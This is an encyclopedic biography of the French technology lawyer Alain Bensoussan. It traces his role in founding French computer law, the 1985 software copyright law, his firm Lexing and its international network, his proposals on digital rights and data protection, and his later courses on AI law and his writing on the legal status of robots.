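# Alain Bensoussan: French technology lawyer and founder of Lexing

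## How did Alain Bensoussan become a computer lawyer?

Alain Bensoussan (born 1951) is a French lawyer who joined the Paris bar in 1978 and made his career in computer law. The French term, *droit de l'informatique*, covers the rules on computer contracts, software, personal data and computer crime as one field. He founded the Paris law firm now called Lexing, and since 2013 he has also worked on the law of robots. A different Alain Bensoussan, a mathematician born in 1940, headed the French space agency from 1996 to 2003. The lawyer's birth year comes from a French defence ministry library record for his later book *IA, robots et droit* (Bensoussan and Bensoussan, 2019).

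Bensoussan studied political science and law, not computing. According to his profile at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where he is a panelist for disputes over internet domain names, he graduated from Sciences Po Paris, the political science institute, in 1976. He also took a law degree, gained the certificate for entry to the bar in 1978, and finished postgraduate study in business law at Nanterre, a university just outside Paris, in 1979. He received his specialist certificates in 1993 and 1995, after some fifteen years of practice.

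In a 2007 interview, Le Magazine Club's *Entretien exclusif avec Alain Bensoussan*, he said that he became a lawyer "a little by chance" and that computing and civil liberties fascinated him. By his account, he took his oath just as France brought out a law that joined the two, the Act of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms, and he gave his first talk on it on 13 January. The magazine's readers were members of a savings bank that he had advised on its website, and the interviewer did not press him on any of this.

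### France around 1978

French lawyers were already arguing about computers by then. The fullest guide to these years is *Quelques jalons pour une histoire du droit de l'informatique* (2020), a history by Warusfel, a law professor at Paris 8 University. He finds that three groups of jurists worked largely separately in the 1970s: some were building databases of legal texts, some worried about contracts for computer systems, and others worried about government files on individuals.

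The contract disputes began with IBM, which stopped billing its programs together with its machines in 1969, under pressure from antitrust actions in the United States. Programs were now bought and sold separately, and nobody was sure how the law classified them. In April 1971 the Paris commercial court ruled against IBM for supplying a publishing house with a computer unfit for the work the customer wanted done, and for failing to give the advice it needed. The court of appeal also found against IBM in July 1972, and French judges later extended this duty to advise to other trades. CIGREF, a club of large companies that used computers, studied IBM's standard service contract in 1971 and had lawyers help it draw up its own model software contract. There was still little case law. When Isabelle de Lamberterie, a researcher at the national research centre CNRS, defended her thesis on computer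 contracts in 1977, she could cite only eleven published decisions and had to find thirty-one unpublished appeal rulings to have enough to study.

Public lawyers dealt with files on individuals. As early as January 1969, Guy Braibant of the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court) argued that government computers should record only what the administration strictly needed, and that people should be able to see the data held on them. According to Warusfel, specialists had been debating the subject for years before *Le Monde* made the debate public in March 1974 by revealing Safari, a plan to connect public databases. Histories often start with that article. A government commission began work after a decree that November, and in 1978 Parliament passed the Data Protection Act, which gave people rights over data about them and created the CNIL, an independent authority that oversees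 the protection of personal data.

Warusfel dates the official birth of computer law to this Act, because it was the first specialised law on computing that France had written from scratch. Hardly anyone used the term "computer law" yet. He finds one isolated article from 1970 with a similar title, "Un droit pour l'informatique", but the decade's other experts wrote about contracts or files without thinking that they shared a discipline. The Act's newness was an advantage for a beginner, since no established lawyer had years of practice under it.

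### A practice of his own

Warusfel and Bensoussan give slightly different accounts of Bensoussan's early practice. Warusfel writes that the young lawyer began to make his name by defending customers against IBM's contracts, when Jean-Claude Dubarry regularly defended IBM in the French courts. Bensoussan told Le Magazine Club that his practice at first dealt mostly with data protection. Both may be right, since lawyers often become known for work that isn't the bulk of their practice. But Warusfel's source for the IBM cases is also Bensoussan, whom he interviewed on 19 April 2019, and Warusfel names no judgment.

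The firm's founding date is also unclear. Bensoussan gives it as 1978, the year he took his oath. Bonnet (2013) gives the same date in *Alain Bensoussan, l'avocat 3.0*, a profile in the legal weekly *La Semaine Juridique*, as does the Best Lawyers directory entry *Alain Bensoussan*. But Warusfel notes that in April 1981 Bensoussan was still the associate of another lawyer, Bernard Cahen.

An associate (*collaborateur*) in France works for another lawyer's practice but may also have clients of his own. Bensoussan could therefore have opened a practice in 1978, a date that rests on his own word, and gone on working for Cahen for three years or more. This fits his recollection in Magazine Décideurs' *Alain Bensoussan* (2014) that his first office was his car and that he drove to his clients. In 2007 he said that he had been an independent practitioner for more than 25 years before the practice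 became a company, about 2004. The 1978 practice was therefore most likely just Bensoussan and his clients, and it grew into the firm with partners and departments that appears in later profiles.

### Giving the field a name

In April 1981 Cahen and Bensoussan published a seven-page article titled "Le droit de l'informatique" ("Computer Law") in the *Gazette du Palais*, a legal newspaper. Warusfel acknowledges that little in it was new, but he values its arrangement. The two lawyers began with the sources of computer law and the notions of information and processing, then treated contracts, personal data and criminal offences as parts of one subject, the computer law of the title. Warusfel considers the article the symbolic start of the decade in which computer law became a discipline. In another article the same month, for the magazine *Informatique et gestion*, Bensoussan argued that the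 field needed work on its terminology and structure before it could be respectable.

He was not alone in this. In 1981, Xavier Linant de Bellefonds, a legal historian who also wrote computer programs, published *L'informatique et le droit*, a short book on computer law and lawyers' use of computers. Jérôme Huet, later a leading professor of the subject, remembered it as the "first explosion" of the period.

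Linant de Bellefonds and Bensoussan soon worked together. With Herbert Maisl, a professor of public law at Nanterre and the CNIL's first legal adviser, they were the main organisers of a series of conferences there, the Entretiens de Nanterre. The second, on 12 March 1982, was titled "Émergence du droit de l'informatique", and its programme described computer law as still incomplete but already distinct. Pierre Catala, who had been deputy rapporteur of the commission behind the 1978 Act, made the bold suggestion there that the law should treat information as something a person can own. Later conferences covered online services in October 1983 and computers at work in January 1985. At Maisl's invitation, Bensoussan also began teaching at Nanterre as a *chargé d'enseignement* (a part-time lecturer), only a few years after studying there.

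The same few people were involved in the field's first institutions. Daniel Duthil had launched a monthly, *Expertises*, as soon as Parliament adopted the 1978 Act, and his publishing house printed the proceedings of the 1982 conference. In 1982 he created the Agence pour la protection des programmes (APP), a software protection agency. Bensoussan drafted its statutes, according to Warusfel, who again relies on the 2019 interview. In 1985 Bensoussan was among the founders of the Association française de droit de l'informatique (AFDI), with Linant de Bellefonds and several practitioners. Its first president was André Bertrand, then head of legal affairs at the computer maker NCR, and Duthil served for a time as treasurer. Pierre Leclercq, a judge who belonged to these circles, called them a "club".

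Also in 1985, Bensoussan published *Droit de l'informatique et de la télématique* with Berger-Levrault, after an earlier proposal to the publisher Lamy failed. *Télématique* was the French word for services that combined computers and telecommunications, such as those on the Minitel terminal. The next year, Lamy published a work on computer law led by Michel Vivant, a professor at Montpellier. It was about a thousand pages long, was updated annually, and became the standard reference.

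Profiles of Bensoussan often credit him with the first treatise on computer law, but they give different dates for it. Bonnet dates it to 1981. Grands Avocats' directory entry, *Cabinet Alain Bensoussan Avocats*, dates the treatise to 1985 and the "concept" of computer law to 1981. The entry is unreliable (it places the 1978 Act in June instead of January), but here it agrees with Warusfel, who records an article in 1981 and a book in 1985. Bonnet probably confused the article with the book.

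With the date corrected, whether Bensoussan wrote the "first treatise" depends on what counts as a treatise. Linant de Bellefonds had published a small book in a pocket series four years earlier. Among the larger works of the later 1980s that set out to cover the whole field, Bensoussan's is the earliest that Warusfel mentions, so the claim is defensible if a treatise has to be comprehensive, though Warusfel does not use the phrase. Warusfel was also not a neutral observer, since his account appeared in a volume in honour of Vivant and he had been one of the Lamy work's authors since 2004. Better evidence of Bensoussan's standing at the time comes from Linant de Bellefonds, who in 1990 named him with Catala and Maisl among the pioneers. That was a colleague's opinion, but it long predates the later profiles.

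### The software law of 1985

Bensoussan's largest claim about these years concerns the law of 3 July 1985, which put software under copyright. Until then, it was unclear how the law protected software. Patents usually protect technical inventions, but French patent law excluded computer programs as such. That left the copyright law of 11 March 1957, which Parliament had written with books, music and paintings in mind.

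Academics had been pressing for software to be protected by copyright for a decade. André Lucas examined the protection of software in a thesis published in 1975, and Xavier Desjeux (1976), Christian Le Stanc (1979) and Robert Plaisant (1983) all argued for applying the 1957 law. Linant de Bellefonds preferred protection designed for software. The courts were also divided. A Senate commission counted about twenty decisions in favour of copyright, in parliamentary papers that the Centre du droit de l'entreprise collected in *La loi relative au droit d'auteur et la protection des logiciels* (1985). But on 4 June 1984 an appeal court held that one should not "sacralise" software by treating it as a work of the mind, and that a patent might suit it better.

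The papers suggest that the law of 1985 did not result from the official working group at the INPI, the French patent office, although Warusfel's brief account could give that impression. The group was set up in 1983 at the request of the industry minister, Laurent Fabius, and reported in June 1984. The minister then chose a separate law for software. Under an early draft, owners would have deposited their programs at the INPI in return for rights lasting between 5 and 20 years. Programs whose detailed specification was new and not obvious could have received stronger protection, similar to a patent.

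The INPI's director, Jean-Claude Combaldieu, defended this plan before the Senate commission on 15 January 1985. He argued mainly that under copyright, an employed programmer could stop an employer from exploiting a program the employer had paid for. French copyright belongs to the person who creates the work, even an employee, and includes moral rights that the author cannot sell, such as the right to withdraw the work. American copyright gave the employer all the rights, so French companies would compete at a disadvantage. He thought that amending the 1957 law on all these points would disfigure it. He added that the law didn't need to name software, since judges were already applying it to piracy.

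The senators agreed with much of his analysis but rejected his solution. Copyright had the advantage that international conventions already protected French works abroad, and the commission proposed to keep it and change the rules that did not suit software. The Senate adopted the amendment on 4 April 1985, without waiting for the one the government had said it would introduce. Under the final law, employers own the software their staff write as part of their duties, authors cannot object to adaptations unless a contract says otherwise, and protection lasts 25 years from the program's creation. The law took effect on 1 January 1986. *La sécurité informatique* (1991), a health insurance circular from Assurance Maladie, records that on 7 March 1986 the full court of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, also accepted copyright in software.

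Bensoussan told Le Magazine Club in 2007 that he had helped draft the 1985 rules and had argued for copyright. He said he then got the courts to recognise programs as works of language, deserving the same protection as music or theatre. Warusfel describes a smaller role, in which Bensoussan made "some" contacts in Parliament, notably with Senator Charles Jolibois, to promote protection through intellectual property. Even this account comes from the 2019 interview.

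Jolibois was a good person to contact because he was the commission's rapporteur, the member who prepares its report, and the amendment came from his commission. But he was listening to many people. Jolibois (1985), in *Rapport au nom de la Commission spéciale sur le projet de loi*, counts 28 hearings before the commission and 22 more before himself between October 1984 and February 1985, on a bill that dealt with much besides software. The commission cited Huet and Lucas, the court decisions and the example of other countries when it explained the amendment.

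Bensoussan may well have helped to persuade the rapporteur and won cases on the point, though he named none in the interview. He cannot have introduced the idea to the courts in 1985, because the Paris court of appeal had accepted it on 2 November 1982. The senators also removed most of the moral rights that a composer or playwright keeps, so programs did not get the same protection as music or theatre.

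## How did his practice grow into a firm and an international network?

Bensoussan's practice grew one subject at a time. In 2007 he told Le Magazine Club that it had three "historic" activities: personal data, software and intellectual property, and computer contracts. The internet became the fourth in 1995. He did not list telecoms, though the firm had a team for it by 2009.

He called personal data his basic skill. Under the 1978 Data Protection Act, companies had to declare many of their files on customers and staff to the CNIL. Lawyers checked what data a client collected and why, prepared the declaration, and dealt with the CNIL if it objected. In 2007, seven people at the firm worked on personal data. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has replaced most declarations with records and risk assessments that companies keep themselves, also with lawyers'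 help. Lexing's September newsletter (2026) lists separate heads for data protection, data protection advice, and compliance and certification.

A software client might be a publisher that wanted to have a licence drafted or to sue someone for copying its program, or a company that had paid for a program and wanted to know who owned it. The 1985 rule on employees' software did not cover outside programmers, so a company that used one still needed a contract to transfer the rights.

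Contract work can last as long as the computer system does. The firm's Best Lawyers profile, *Lexing Avocats*, lists the stages at which the firm steps in: the call for tenders, the negotiation, the division of the project into phases, the running of the contract and any dispute. French courts often appoint a technical expert to find out why a system failed, and the lawyer argues the client's case before both the expert and the judge. Bensoussan said in 2007 that he had drafted the first licences and maintenance contracts in France. The claim about licences is hard to believe, because CIGREF had a model contract in 1971, when he was about twenty.

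Bensoussan reportedly once defended customers against IBM, but his clients now include technology suppliers. In 2024, *Industry focus* in the Legal 500 directory of law firms listed SAP, Accenture and DXC Technology among the firm's clients, alongside the car parts maker Valeo and the construction group Vinci.

Legal 500's *Technologies de l'information, informatique, internet et télécoms* (2009) lists a telecoms team under Frédéric Forster, separate from the teams for computer law and electronic communications. It is unclear when telecoms became a separate activity, but Bensoussan's 1985 book already covered online services. Telecoms lawyers typically deal with operators' authorisations, agreements to connect networks, and disputes before the regulator.

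A more basic problem for the first internet clients was that nobody was sure how existing law applied to a web page. Miannay and Casile (1999), in *Nouvelles technologies de l'information et de la communication et anciens instruments*, count only sixteen French court decisions on the internet in 1996 and 1997. Bensoussan almost certainly appeared in one of them.

### The "virtual home" in court

The case was about Raymond Queneau's *Cent mille milliards de poèmes*, a book of ten sonnets cut into strips, one line to a strip, which readers can combine into a hundred thousand billion different poems. Jérôme B., a researcher at the CNRS laboratory LAAS, used the book for a program that combined the lines. In January 1997 a sworn agent of the software protection agency APP found the program online. Queneau's son sued for copyright infringement and asked for 450,000 francs in provisional damages,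 and the publisher Gallimard joined him.

The 1997 order of the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris in *Jean-Marie Q. c/ Jérôme B. et le laboratoire d'automatique* lists two lawyers, Bitoun for the son and "Me Bensoussan", with no first name, for the other side. The defence relied on the "virtual home" (*domicile virtuel*), a concept Bensoussan says he invented, and his firm later put the order on its website. The APP was an awkward opponent for him because he had reportedly drafted its statutes.

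Miannay and Casile explain the theory that a web page closed to the public is an extension of its author's home. Only the laboratory's researchers were supposed to reach the server that held the program. The defence argued that the agent had got in through a security flaw in Internet Explorer 3.0, had therefore entered the researcher's virtual home, and could not use what he found there as evidence. It also argued that the case belonged in Toulouse, that nobody could sue the laboratory because it had no legal personality, and that the program was private research in the spirit of the book.

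The judge rejected the procedural objections. He held that the agent's report was valid evidence because the laboratory was responsible for its firewall's failure. But he found that this technical failure did not amount to infringement, since the laboratory had meant to keep the program private. The researcher had also deleted the file. The judge ordered nothing against the defendants, but he dismissed their counterclaims and left each side to pay its own costs.

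Bensoussan told Le Magazine Club that he had won major trials on the virtual home and that the theory had then become case law. The Queneau order supports the first claim better than the second. The judge accepted that the program was private, which is close to what the theory was meant to establish, but he never used the term "virtual home" in his reasoning, and he admitted the evidence that the theory was supposed to exclude.

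The virtual home theory had also come up a year earlier, when music publishers sued over Jacques Brel songs that engineering students had put on their web pages. Giudicelli (1997) reports in *Reproduction of musical works protected by copyright by digitalisation and on-line publication* that the court held the students had encouraged collective use of the songs, because outsiders could visit the pages and copy them. Giudicelli does not name the students' lawyers. According to Miannay and Casile, the judge called the theory original but left it for a full trial. Miannay and Casile concluded in 1999 that French law had no such category.

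Both results depended on whether outsiders could visit the pages. The same was true in May 1997, five weeks before the Queneau order, when the Paris court dealt with another website that reproduced the same book. The court refused to treat this as private copying because anyone on the internet could visit the pages, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### A savings bank's website

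Most of the firm's internet work never reached a court. In 2007 Bensoussan described one job, a website that the savings bank Caisse d'Epargne Ile-de-France Paris had built for its members. He classed it as an information site. He said the law required a site to make clear whether its creator was a publisher of information or a seller of products and services, and that the two had different obligations.

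He then found that five bodies of law applied to the site. Data protection law applied because the site handled information about members. The law of 21 June 2004 on the digital economy governed online services in general. Members of a French savings bank can also hold shares in it, so a page that encouraged people to buy them might count as an appeal for the public's savings, which fell under the financial markets authority's rules. Consumer law governed promotions and gifts, and media law governed the articles. He later mentioned a sixth, the intellectual property code.

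Clients face a difficulty because one page can fall under several of these subjects at once. For example, an article offering members a gift in return for their email address raises questions of both advertising and personal data, and a lawyer who knows only one of the two may approve it too quickly. Bensoussan argued that only a specialised firm could combine all this knowledge. This was also his sales pitch, and he said frankly that the bank was partly getting "a signature, a credibility" from his firm.

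### From one lawyer to a company

The practice became a company around 2004. By 2007 it had 120 staff, including 70 lawyers, according to Bensoussan. Today it is a *société d'exercice libéral par actions simplifiée*, a company form for regulated professions, with share capital of about €10.9 million.

The firm began growing well before it changed its legal form. According to its profile in the 2009 edition of Legal 500, it opened offices outside Paris in 1990, and by 2009 it had a second office in Grenoble and partner firms in four other French towns. It listed thirteen fields of work, including space, energy and electronic health, and offered what it called legal outsourcing alongside advice and litigation.

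The firm says it was first certified for quality in 1998. The standard, now ISO 9001, requires an organisation to write down its procedures, follow them and correct its mistakes. An outside auditor checks that it does so, but not whether its legal advice is right. Bensoussan's Best Lawyers entry describes the firm as the first in France to obtain such a certificate, but this is the firm's own claim. The certificate may matter to clients, one of whom praises the firm's standardised procedures in Legal 500's comments on its data protection work.

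In 2014 Bensoussan told Magazine Décideurs that he shared a room with three heads of department, and that the firm's rooms had neither names nor numbers, so people found their way by the works of art in them. Bonnet reported in 2013 that the firm had gone entirely paperless.

From 2009 to 2011 Bensoussan was president of ANAAFA, an association that helps French lawyers with their accounts and taxes. There, according to Bonnet, he created the first trade fair on using computers to practise law. Pierre-Olivier Sur, a friend who was about to become head of the Paris bar, hoped Bensoussan would bring the same ideas to the bar and even wondered about law firms with no offices.

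The firm has gradually dropped its founder's name. Alain Bensoussan Avocats became Lexing Alain Bensoussan Avocats, and the firm calls itself just Lexing in its 2026 newsletters, although some directories still use the longer names.

The firm also has two subsidiaries. Lexing Editions publishes the magazine *Planète Robots*, while the firm itself sells a newsletter for data protection officers, who oversee compliance inside an organisation. Lexing Technologies sells online software for GDPR compliance, contract management and cybersecurity, and its consultants also work alongside the firm's lawyers. For a September 2026 talk on fraudulent domain names, for instance, the firm paired its head of industrial property advice with a security specialist from Lexing Technologies.

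### The Lexing network

From 1992, Bensoussan's firm had agreements with lawyers in Germany, the United States and Japan to cover foreign law it could not advise on by itself. According to Bonnet, he created Lexing, an international network of technology lawyers, in early 2012. In December 2014 he told Magazine Décideurs that the network was "really" taking shape after five years of groundwork, which would put the start of that work around 2009.

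The members are independent firms, not branches of the Paris firm. Michalsons, a South African firm, keeps its own name and services and presents Lexing as its network (Giles, 2024, *Lexing Network of International Technology Lawyers*). The network is mainly for clients who operate in several countries. The Paris firm says in an earlier directory profile, Best Lawyers' *Lexing Alain Bensoussan Avocats*, that members in each country contribute their knowledge of local law and together give the client a solution that is lawful everywhere. A company launching an app in ten countries could get one coordinated answer instead of ten separate opinions. The firm calls Lexing the first international network of its kind, but this too is its own description.

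The members have also experimented with a "virtual joint office" in the metaverse, a shared online world. Legal 500 listed the Paris firm's advice to the network on this office among the firm's main work in 2024.

That earlier profile counted about thirty firms. By June 2026 the network had 42 members in 41 countries. Yii Attorneys of Cameroon, represented by Esther Sandrine Ngom, is among the newest, and Lexing (2026) announced its arrival in the spring. The Paris firm also planned a free day-long conference on robotics and AI with the network's experts for 3 November 2026.

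### Rankings and his present role

Legal directories rate the firm highly, though not all place it at the top. In 2009 Legal 500 put it in the first group of six firms for information technology and called it a "guru". In 2026 Chambers ranks it in Band 3 for technology, media and telecoms in France, level with Hogan Lovells and Taylor Wessing and below Bird & Bird. That category is wider than the firm's field, and Chambers describes the firm as a "boutique" for technology and data privacy. Legal 500's current commentary, in *Alain Bensoussan-Avocats Lexing*, lists audits, computer contracts and outsourcing as the firm's core work. The firm reports that it has received five stars for technology law every year from 2019 to 2026 in the list by the magazine *Le Point* and the data company Statista.

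These rankings mostly measure reputation. Chambers researchers interview thousands of clients a year about lawyers' technical ability, conduct, service and commercial sense, according to its *Global Law Firm Networks* (2026). Best Lawyers surveys other lawyers instead, according to *Benoît De Roquefeuil*, its profile of one of Bensoussan's colleagues. Neither method measures how often a firm wins cases. Lawyers' descriptions of their awards also need some care. The biography in Bensoussan's Best Lawyers entry says he has been "Lawyer of the Year" every year since 2011, but the awards listed below it stop at 2015.

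Chambers lists Bensoussan under "Senior Statespeople", a category outside its numbered bands, and notes that he handles both disputes and advice. He told Magazine Décideurs in 2014 that he would retire after his death. In September 2026 Lexing's newsletter named him as the firm's president and described him as an *avocat* (a practising lawyer) and a specialist in computer and new technology law. The formal record of who may practise is the roll of the Paris bar, not the firm's description. The newsletter also advertised a talk on the CNIL's latest annual report that he was to give that month with Chloé Torres, head of the data protection department.

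## What has he written and taught?

Bensoussan has written mainly for people who apply technology law at work, such as company lawyers, IT managers and data protection staff. Most of his books are practical manuals, and he produced many of them with colleagues. He has also promoted several legal ideas of his own, mostly in interviews and working groups.

### Guides and manuals

After his 1985 book on computer law, the Paris publisher Hermès gave his name to a series of guides. *Mémento-guide Alain Bensoussan*, the record of the series in the Japanese library catalogue CiNii, lists thirteen volumes from 1991 to 2001, counting new editions. It lists him as a director or author of only four, and as sole director of just one, the 1996 edition of the telecoms guide. Jean-François Forgeron directed the software guide (1994) and Isabelle Demnard-Tellier the one on multimedia (1996 and 1998). Some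 guides covered narrow subjects, such as direct marketing or the tax rules for computerised accounts.

Bensoussan also directed the 127-page internet guide *Internet, aspects juridiques* (1996). He told Le Magazine Club in 2007 that it came out in June 1996 and was the first book on the subject. The legal publisher Dalloz brought out a much longer book the same year, Tortello and Lointier's *Internet pour les juristes*. The catalogue lists no month for it, so Bensoussan's may have come first, but probably not by much.

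His manuals for Francis Lefebvre, a publisher of reference works for businesses and their advisers, are much larger. Bensoussan's *Informatique Télécoms Internet* (2001) covers regulation, contracts, tax and networks in 925 pages, with the law as of 1 July 2001. A fourth edition was due in early 2008. Alain Hollande, another practising lawyer, also wrote such manuals. He published one on computer contracts in 1984 and a broader one on computer law in 1998, according to the national library's record, BnF's *Alain Hollande (1942-2018)*.

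In 2007 Bensoussan said he had just finished a 1,000-page treatise on data protection. It appeared in February 2008, and the second edition, *Informatique et libertés* (2010), has 966 pages. He is the named author, though the publisher's editors helped produce it. Alex Türk, then president of the CNIL, wrote the preface.

Bensoussan coordinated *Code informatique, fichiers et libertés*, a book of about 900 pages published in 2014 by the Belgian publisher Larcier. It collects the main data protection texts with commentary and recent case law. He told Archimag (2014), a magazine for archivists and information managers, that he meant it first for data protection correspondents, whom French companies could appoint to oversee their compliance, but also for IT, personnel, marketing and legal departments. The printed text uses legal terms, but each chapter comes with a video in which he explains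 the subject in everyday language.

The GDPR soon made much of this material out of date, and the firm wrote a new commentary that goes through the regulation article by article and gives practical advice. Institut Louis Bachelier's *BENSOUSSAN Alain*, a list of his publications, includes French editions of the commentary from 2016 to 2018, which he wrote with colleagues such as Céline Avignon and Chloé Torres. An English-language book with other co-authors followed in 2018.

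One earlier book, *Le cabinet d'avocats: création, gestion et développement*, was for lawyers running their own practices and covered starting, managing and expanding a law firm. Bonnet dates it to 1996.

### Digital human rights and the virtual home

Grands Avocats credits Bensoussan with eight new legal theories between 1981 and 2003, and dates "digital human rights" to 2000. He argued in 2007 that "binary" life matters as much as "molecular" life, so people need rights suited to their lives online in addition to existing human rights.

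Bensoussan was the rapporteur of a 29-person working group in Issy-les-Moulineaux, a town next to Paris. Its mayor, the former minister André Santini, chaired the group. In its white paper, Santini and Bensoussan's *Droits de l'homme numérique* (2000), the group noted that most recent rules on information technology had technical aims. It wanted a declaration of rights instead, modelled partly on the European Union's draft charter of fundamental rights. The rights would include a digital identity, confidentiality, anonymity and access to public services online.

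The group mainly argued against leaving the internet to regulate itself. Companies can agree on rules for buying and selling, but people also use the internet to speak, organise and conduct their private lives, and what suits companies or consumers in those areas may not suit the public. The group accepted that a national law might not work well, citing the Yahoo case, in which France was trying to make an American company block pages illegal in France. But it did not think the internet's worldwide reach was a reason to give up on rights.

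Bensoussan returned to the subject in 2009, in a smaller group that the politician Hervé Morin had set up. The group drafted a declaration of eight articles, which the firm later put online as Lexing's *Déclaration des droits fondamentaux numériques* (2014). Under the article on anonymity, people should not have to pay to remain anonymous. The group's example was the Paris transport pass, whose anonymous version cost five euros more.

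The second article treats personal information systems as a private home. It reuses the idea of the virtual home, which Grands Avocats dates to 1996 and which the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris did not adopt in the Queneau case. The declaration extended the idea from web pages to email accounts, mobile devices and social network accounts behind a password, and called for penalties for violating them. Breaking into a computer system had been a crime in France since 1988, so the article would have mattered most for people who are allowed to enter a system but shouldn't read everything in it, such as employers.

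The declaration was only a proposal, and others were working on the same problems. The Senate had already published a report on privacy and digital memory, Détraigne and Escoffier's *Respect de la vie privée à l'heure des mémoires numériques* (2009), and the National Assembly followed with Bloche and Verchère's *Les droits de l'individu dans la révolution numérique* (2011). In June 2009 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, relied on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man to hold that freedom of expression includes access to online services. The ruling supported the proposed declaration's first article, on internet access, but it also suggested that existing rights could provide some of the protections the new ones were meant to add.

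### Who owns personal data?

The declaration's most disputable article gives people ownership of the digital information about them. Bensoussan went further in 2014, when he told Archimag that a market in personal data was coming and that people would sell their own. Critics object that nobody should be able to sign away something so personal. He answered that selling data takes nothing away from people, because they still have it afterwards.

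This reply is weaker than it looks because the seller keeps a copy but loses control over what the buyer does with the other copy. Data protection law exists to protect that control. Ownership also works badly for information about several people, such as a family's genetic data or a message between friends.

In a 2014 study, the Conseil d'État advised against the ownership of personal data that Bensoussan favoured. It preferred a right for people to decide how others use their data, which Parliament added to the 1978 Act in 2016. Bensoussan still spoke at the Conseil d'État's conference on fundamental rights and digital technology in February 2015.

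The GDPR is closer to another of his proposals. He wanted companies to automatically copy the data they hold on each person into personal online storage, so that everyone could be the "archivist" of their own past. Under the GDPR, people can get a copy of their data, and in some cases move the data they provided to another service, but they have to ask each company.

In the same interview, however, he called for freer use of biometrics, such as paying in a supermarket by hand shape or voice, provided that people keep full control of their data.

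### A right to disappear

In 2007, Bensoussan described the right to be forgotten as a right to "reset to zero", which would let people "die on the net" by removing all the data about them.

The white paper of 2000 had treated the same idea more carefully. In favour of the idea, the group argued that people need to forget painful parts of their lives, and that living together may become impossible if everyone's past is fixed for good. It added that old databases are unreliable, citing checks by an American consumer group that had found errors in 90% of the files sold. Against the idea, it noted that people could already have data corrected and that mass deletion might leave historians with nothing to study. The group settled on something narrower than a reset, in which doubtful information would be deleted and people could ask a court to destroy data stored for purposes contrary to human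 dignity.

Under the 2009 declaration, people could withdraw information about themselves unless this seriously harmed whoever held it or interfered with public information or the historical record. A company could therefore keep its customer file. By 2014 Bensoussan himself was speaking of a balance between forgetting and the right to know.

Current EU law is much closer to these later versions than to the reset. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in certain cases, for example when a company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, historical research and court claims. Someone who closes an account with an online shop can usually have their browsing profile deleted, but the shop has to keep the invoices for its bookkeeping. A newspaper can often keep a true article online,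 and no single request removes a person from the whole internet.

A speaker's biography for the 2015 conference, in the Conseil d'État's *La France dans la transformation numérique* (2015), names Bensoussan as an originator of the digital right to be forgotten. He was early. The white paper discussed the idea sixteen years before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and he argued for the broad version nine years before it. But the 1978 Act already let people have inaccurate or outdated data erased, and being early is not evidence that the EU's drafters used his work.

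### Privacy at work

"Residual privacy", the most practical of these ideas, means that employees keep some private life at work, even on the employer's equipment. In *Nouvelles technologies et salariés*, a June 2008 Lexing interview, Bensoussan said that employees may, for example, send personal emails, phone relatives and store family photos on a work computer, provided they do not overdo it.

Grands Avocats dates Bensoussan's concept of residual privacy to 2003, but the Cour de cassation had already ruled in the Nikon case on 2 October 2001 that employees have a right to privacy even during working hours. Bensoussan himself credited that ruling, so his contribution was probably the name and the advice he built on it.

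Later rulings narrowed the right. In October 2006 the court held that files on a work computer count as professional unless the employee has marked them as personal, so an employer can open an unmarked file while the employee is away. If the employer doubts that a file marked personal really is, Bensoussan advised opening it with the employee and preferably a staff representative present. An employee who encrypts the whole computer without permission can be fired, as happened in the October 2006 case.

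Bensoussan thought that the right was settled but its limits were vague. He advised companies to write a charter setting out what personal use they allow, how they check for abuse and what happens to people who break the rules. Without one, an employee can argue that nobody explained the limits. He also wanted Parliament to clarify the law.

In the same interview he complained about the rules on data protection correspondents. An organisation in which more than 50 people handled personal data generally had to choose its correspondent from its own staff, and he wanted to raise this limit so that more organisations could hire outsiders. Law firms stood to gain from this change. The GDPR has since let organisations of any size use an outside data protection officer.

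### Courses and conferences

Since his early post at Nanterre, much of Bensoussan's teaching has been for working professionals. His firm holds regular breakfast talks, and in 2014 he said it tried to post a new video on YouTube every two weeks. He compared the videos to pleading in court, where a lawyer also tells a story. According to Best Lawyers, he has also chaired a commission on the "Rights of the Digital Person" at the Union internationale des avocats (UIA), an international lawyers' association.

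His colleagues now do most of the firm's public teaching. Lexing's 2026 conference programme has 32 two-hour online sessions, on subjects from tax audits to health data. Bensoussan appears in one, the September talk on the CNIL.

Bensoussan teaches two of the eleven courses on AI and security in Lexing's *Catalogue des formations IA 2026* (2026). A half-day course costs €900 per person before tax, and a full-day course costs €2,000. Participants assess their own progress by questionnaire and receive a certificate of attendance.

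The first of his courses explains the EU AI Act to company lawyers. It begins with the technology, including the difference between an algorithm, code, data and software, because lawyers first have to decide whether a product is an AI system. It then covers the Act's categories. The Act bans some uses of AI and, for other uses, sets duties according to the risk and the company's role. For example, a company that uses AI to sort job applications is the "deployer" of a high-risk system, while the software's supplier is its "provider" and has heavier duties. The course also covers contracts for generative AI, in which the two sides must settle who owns the results and who pays if something goes wrong.

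His second course, on expert use of ChatGPT, is for practising lawyers. Frédéric Forster teaches the beginners' level and Jérémy Bensoussan the advanced one. Alain Bensoussan's course mostly teaches lawyers how to set up a conversation, improve an answer step by step, and use voice, web search, image analysis and customised versions of ChatGPT. They also learn to draft documents and opinions with it and to check what it produces. The catalogue lists no entry requirements, even for the expert level.

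He also teaches a one-day course with Céline Avignon and Marie Soulez that gives more time to professional ethics. Its programme, *Formation IA pour avocats*, draws on the UIA's guidelines for lawyers who use AI. Lawyers must understand the tools they use, be open with clients about them and protect professional secrecy, so they may not enter confidential information into a tool they do not control. They also remain responsible for the result and must check its sources and correct errors before relying on it.

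## How did his practice turn to robots and AI?

Bensoussan dates his case for robot personality to early 2013, when he argued for a special form of legal personality for autonomous robots in a column in the January–February issue of the magazine *Planète Robots*. Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which people and organizations such as companies have. Lexing keeps the column online.

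In the column, he wrote that it made no sense at that stage to give a robot the right to life, to vote or to work. He found it hard to imagine a robot being criminally liable, because that would require judgement and constant control over its acts. He thought a robot might be able to answer for damage only through its master, as a child does through its parents. Even so, he thought a status comparable to a company's was worth exploring.

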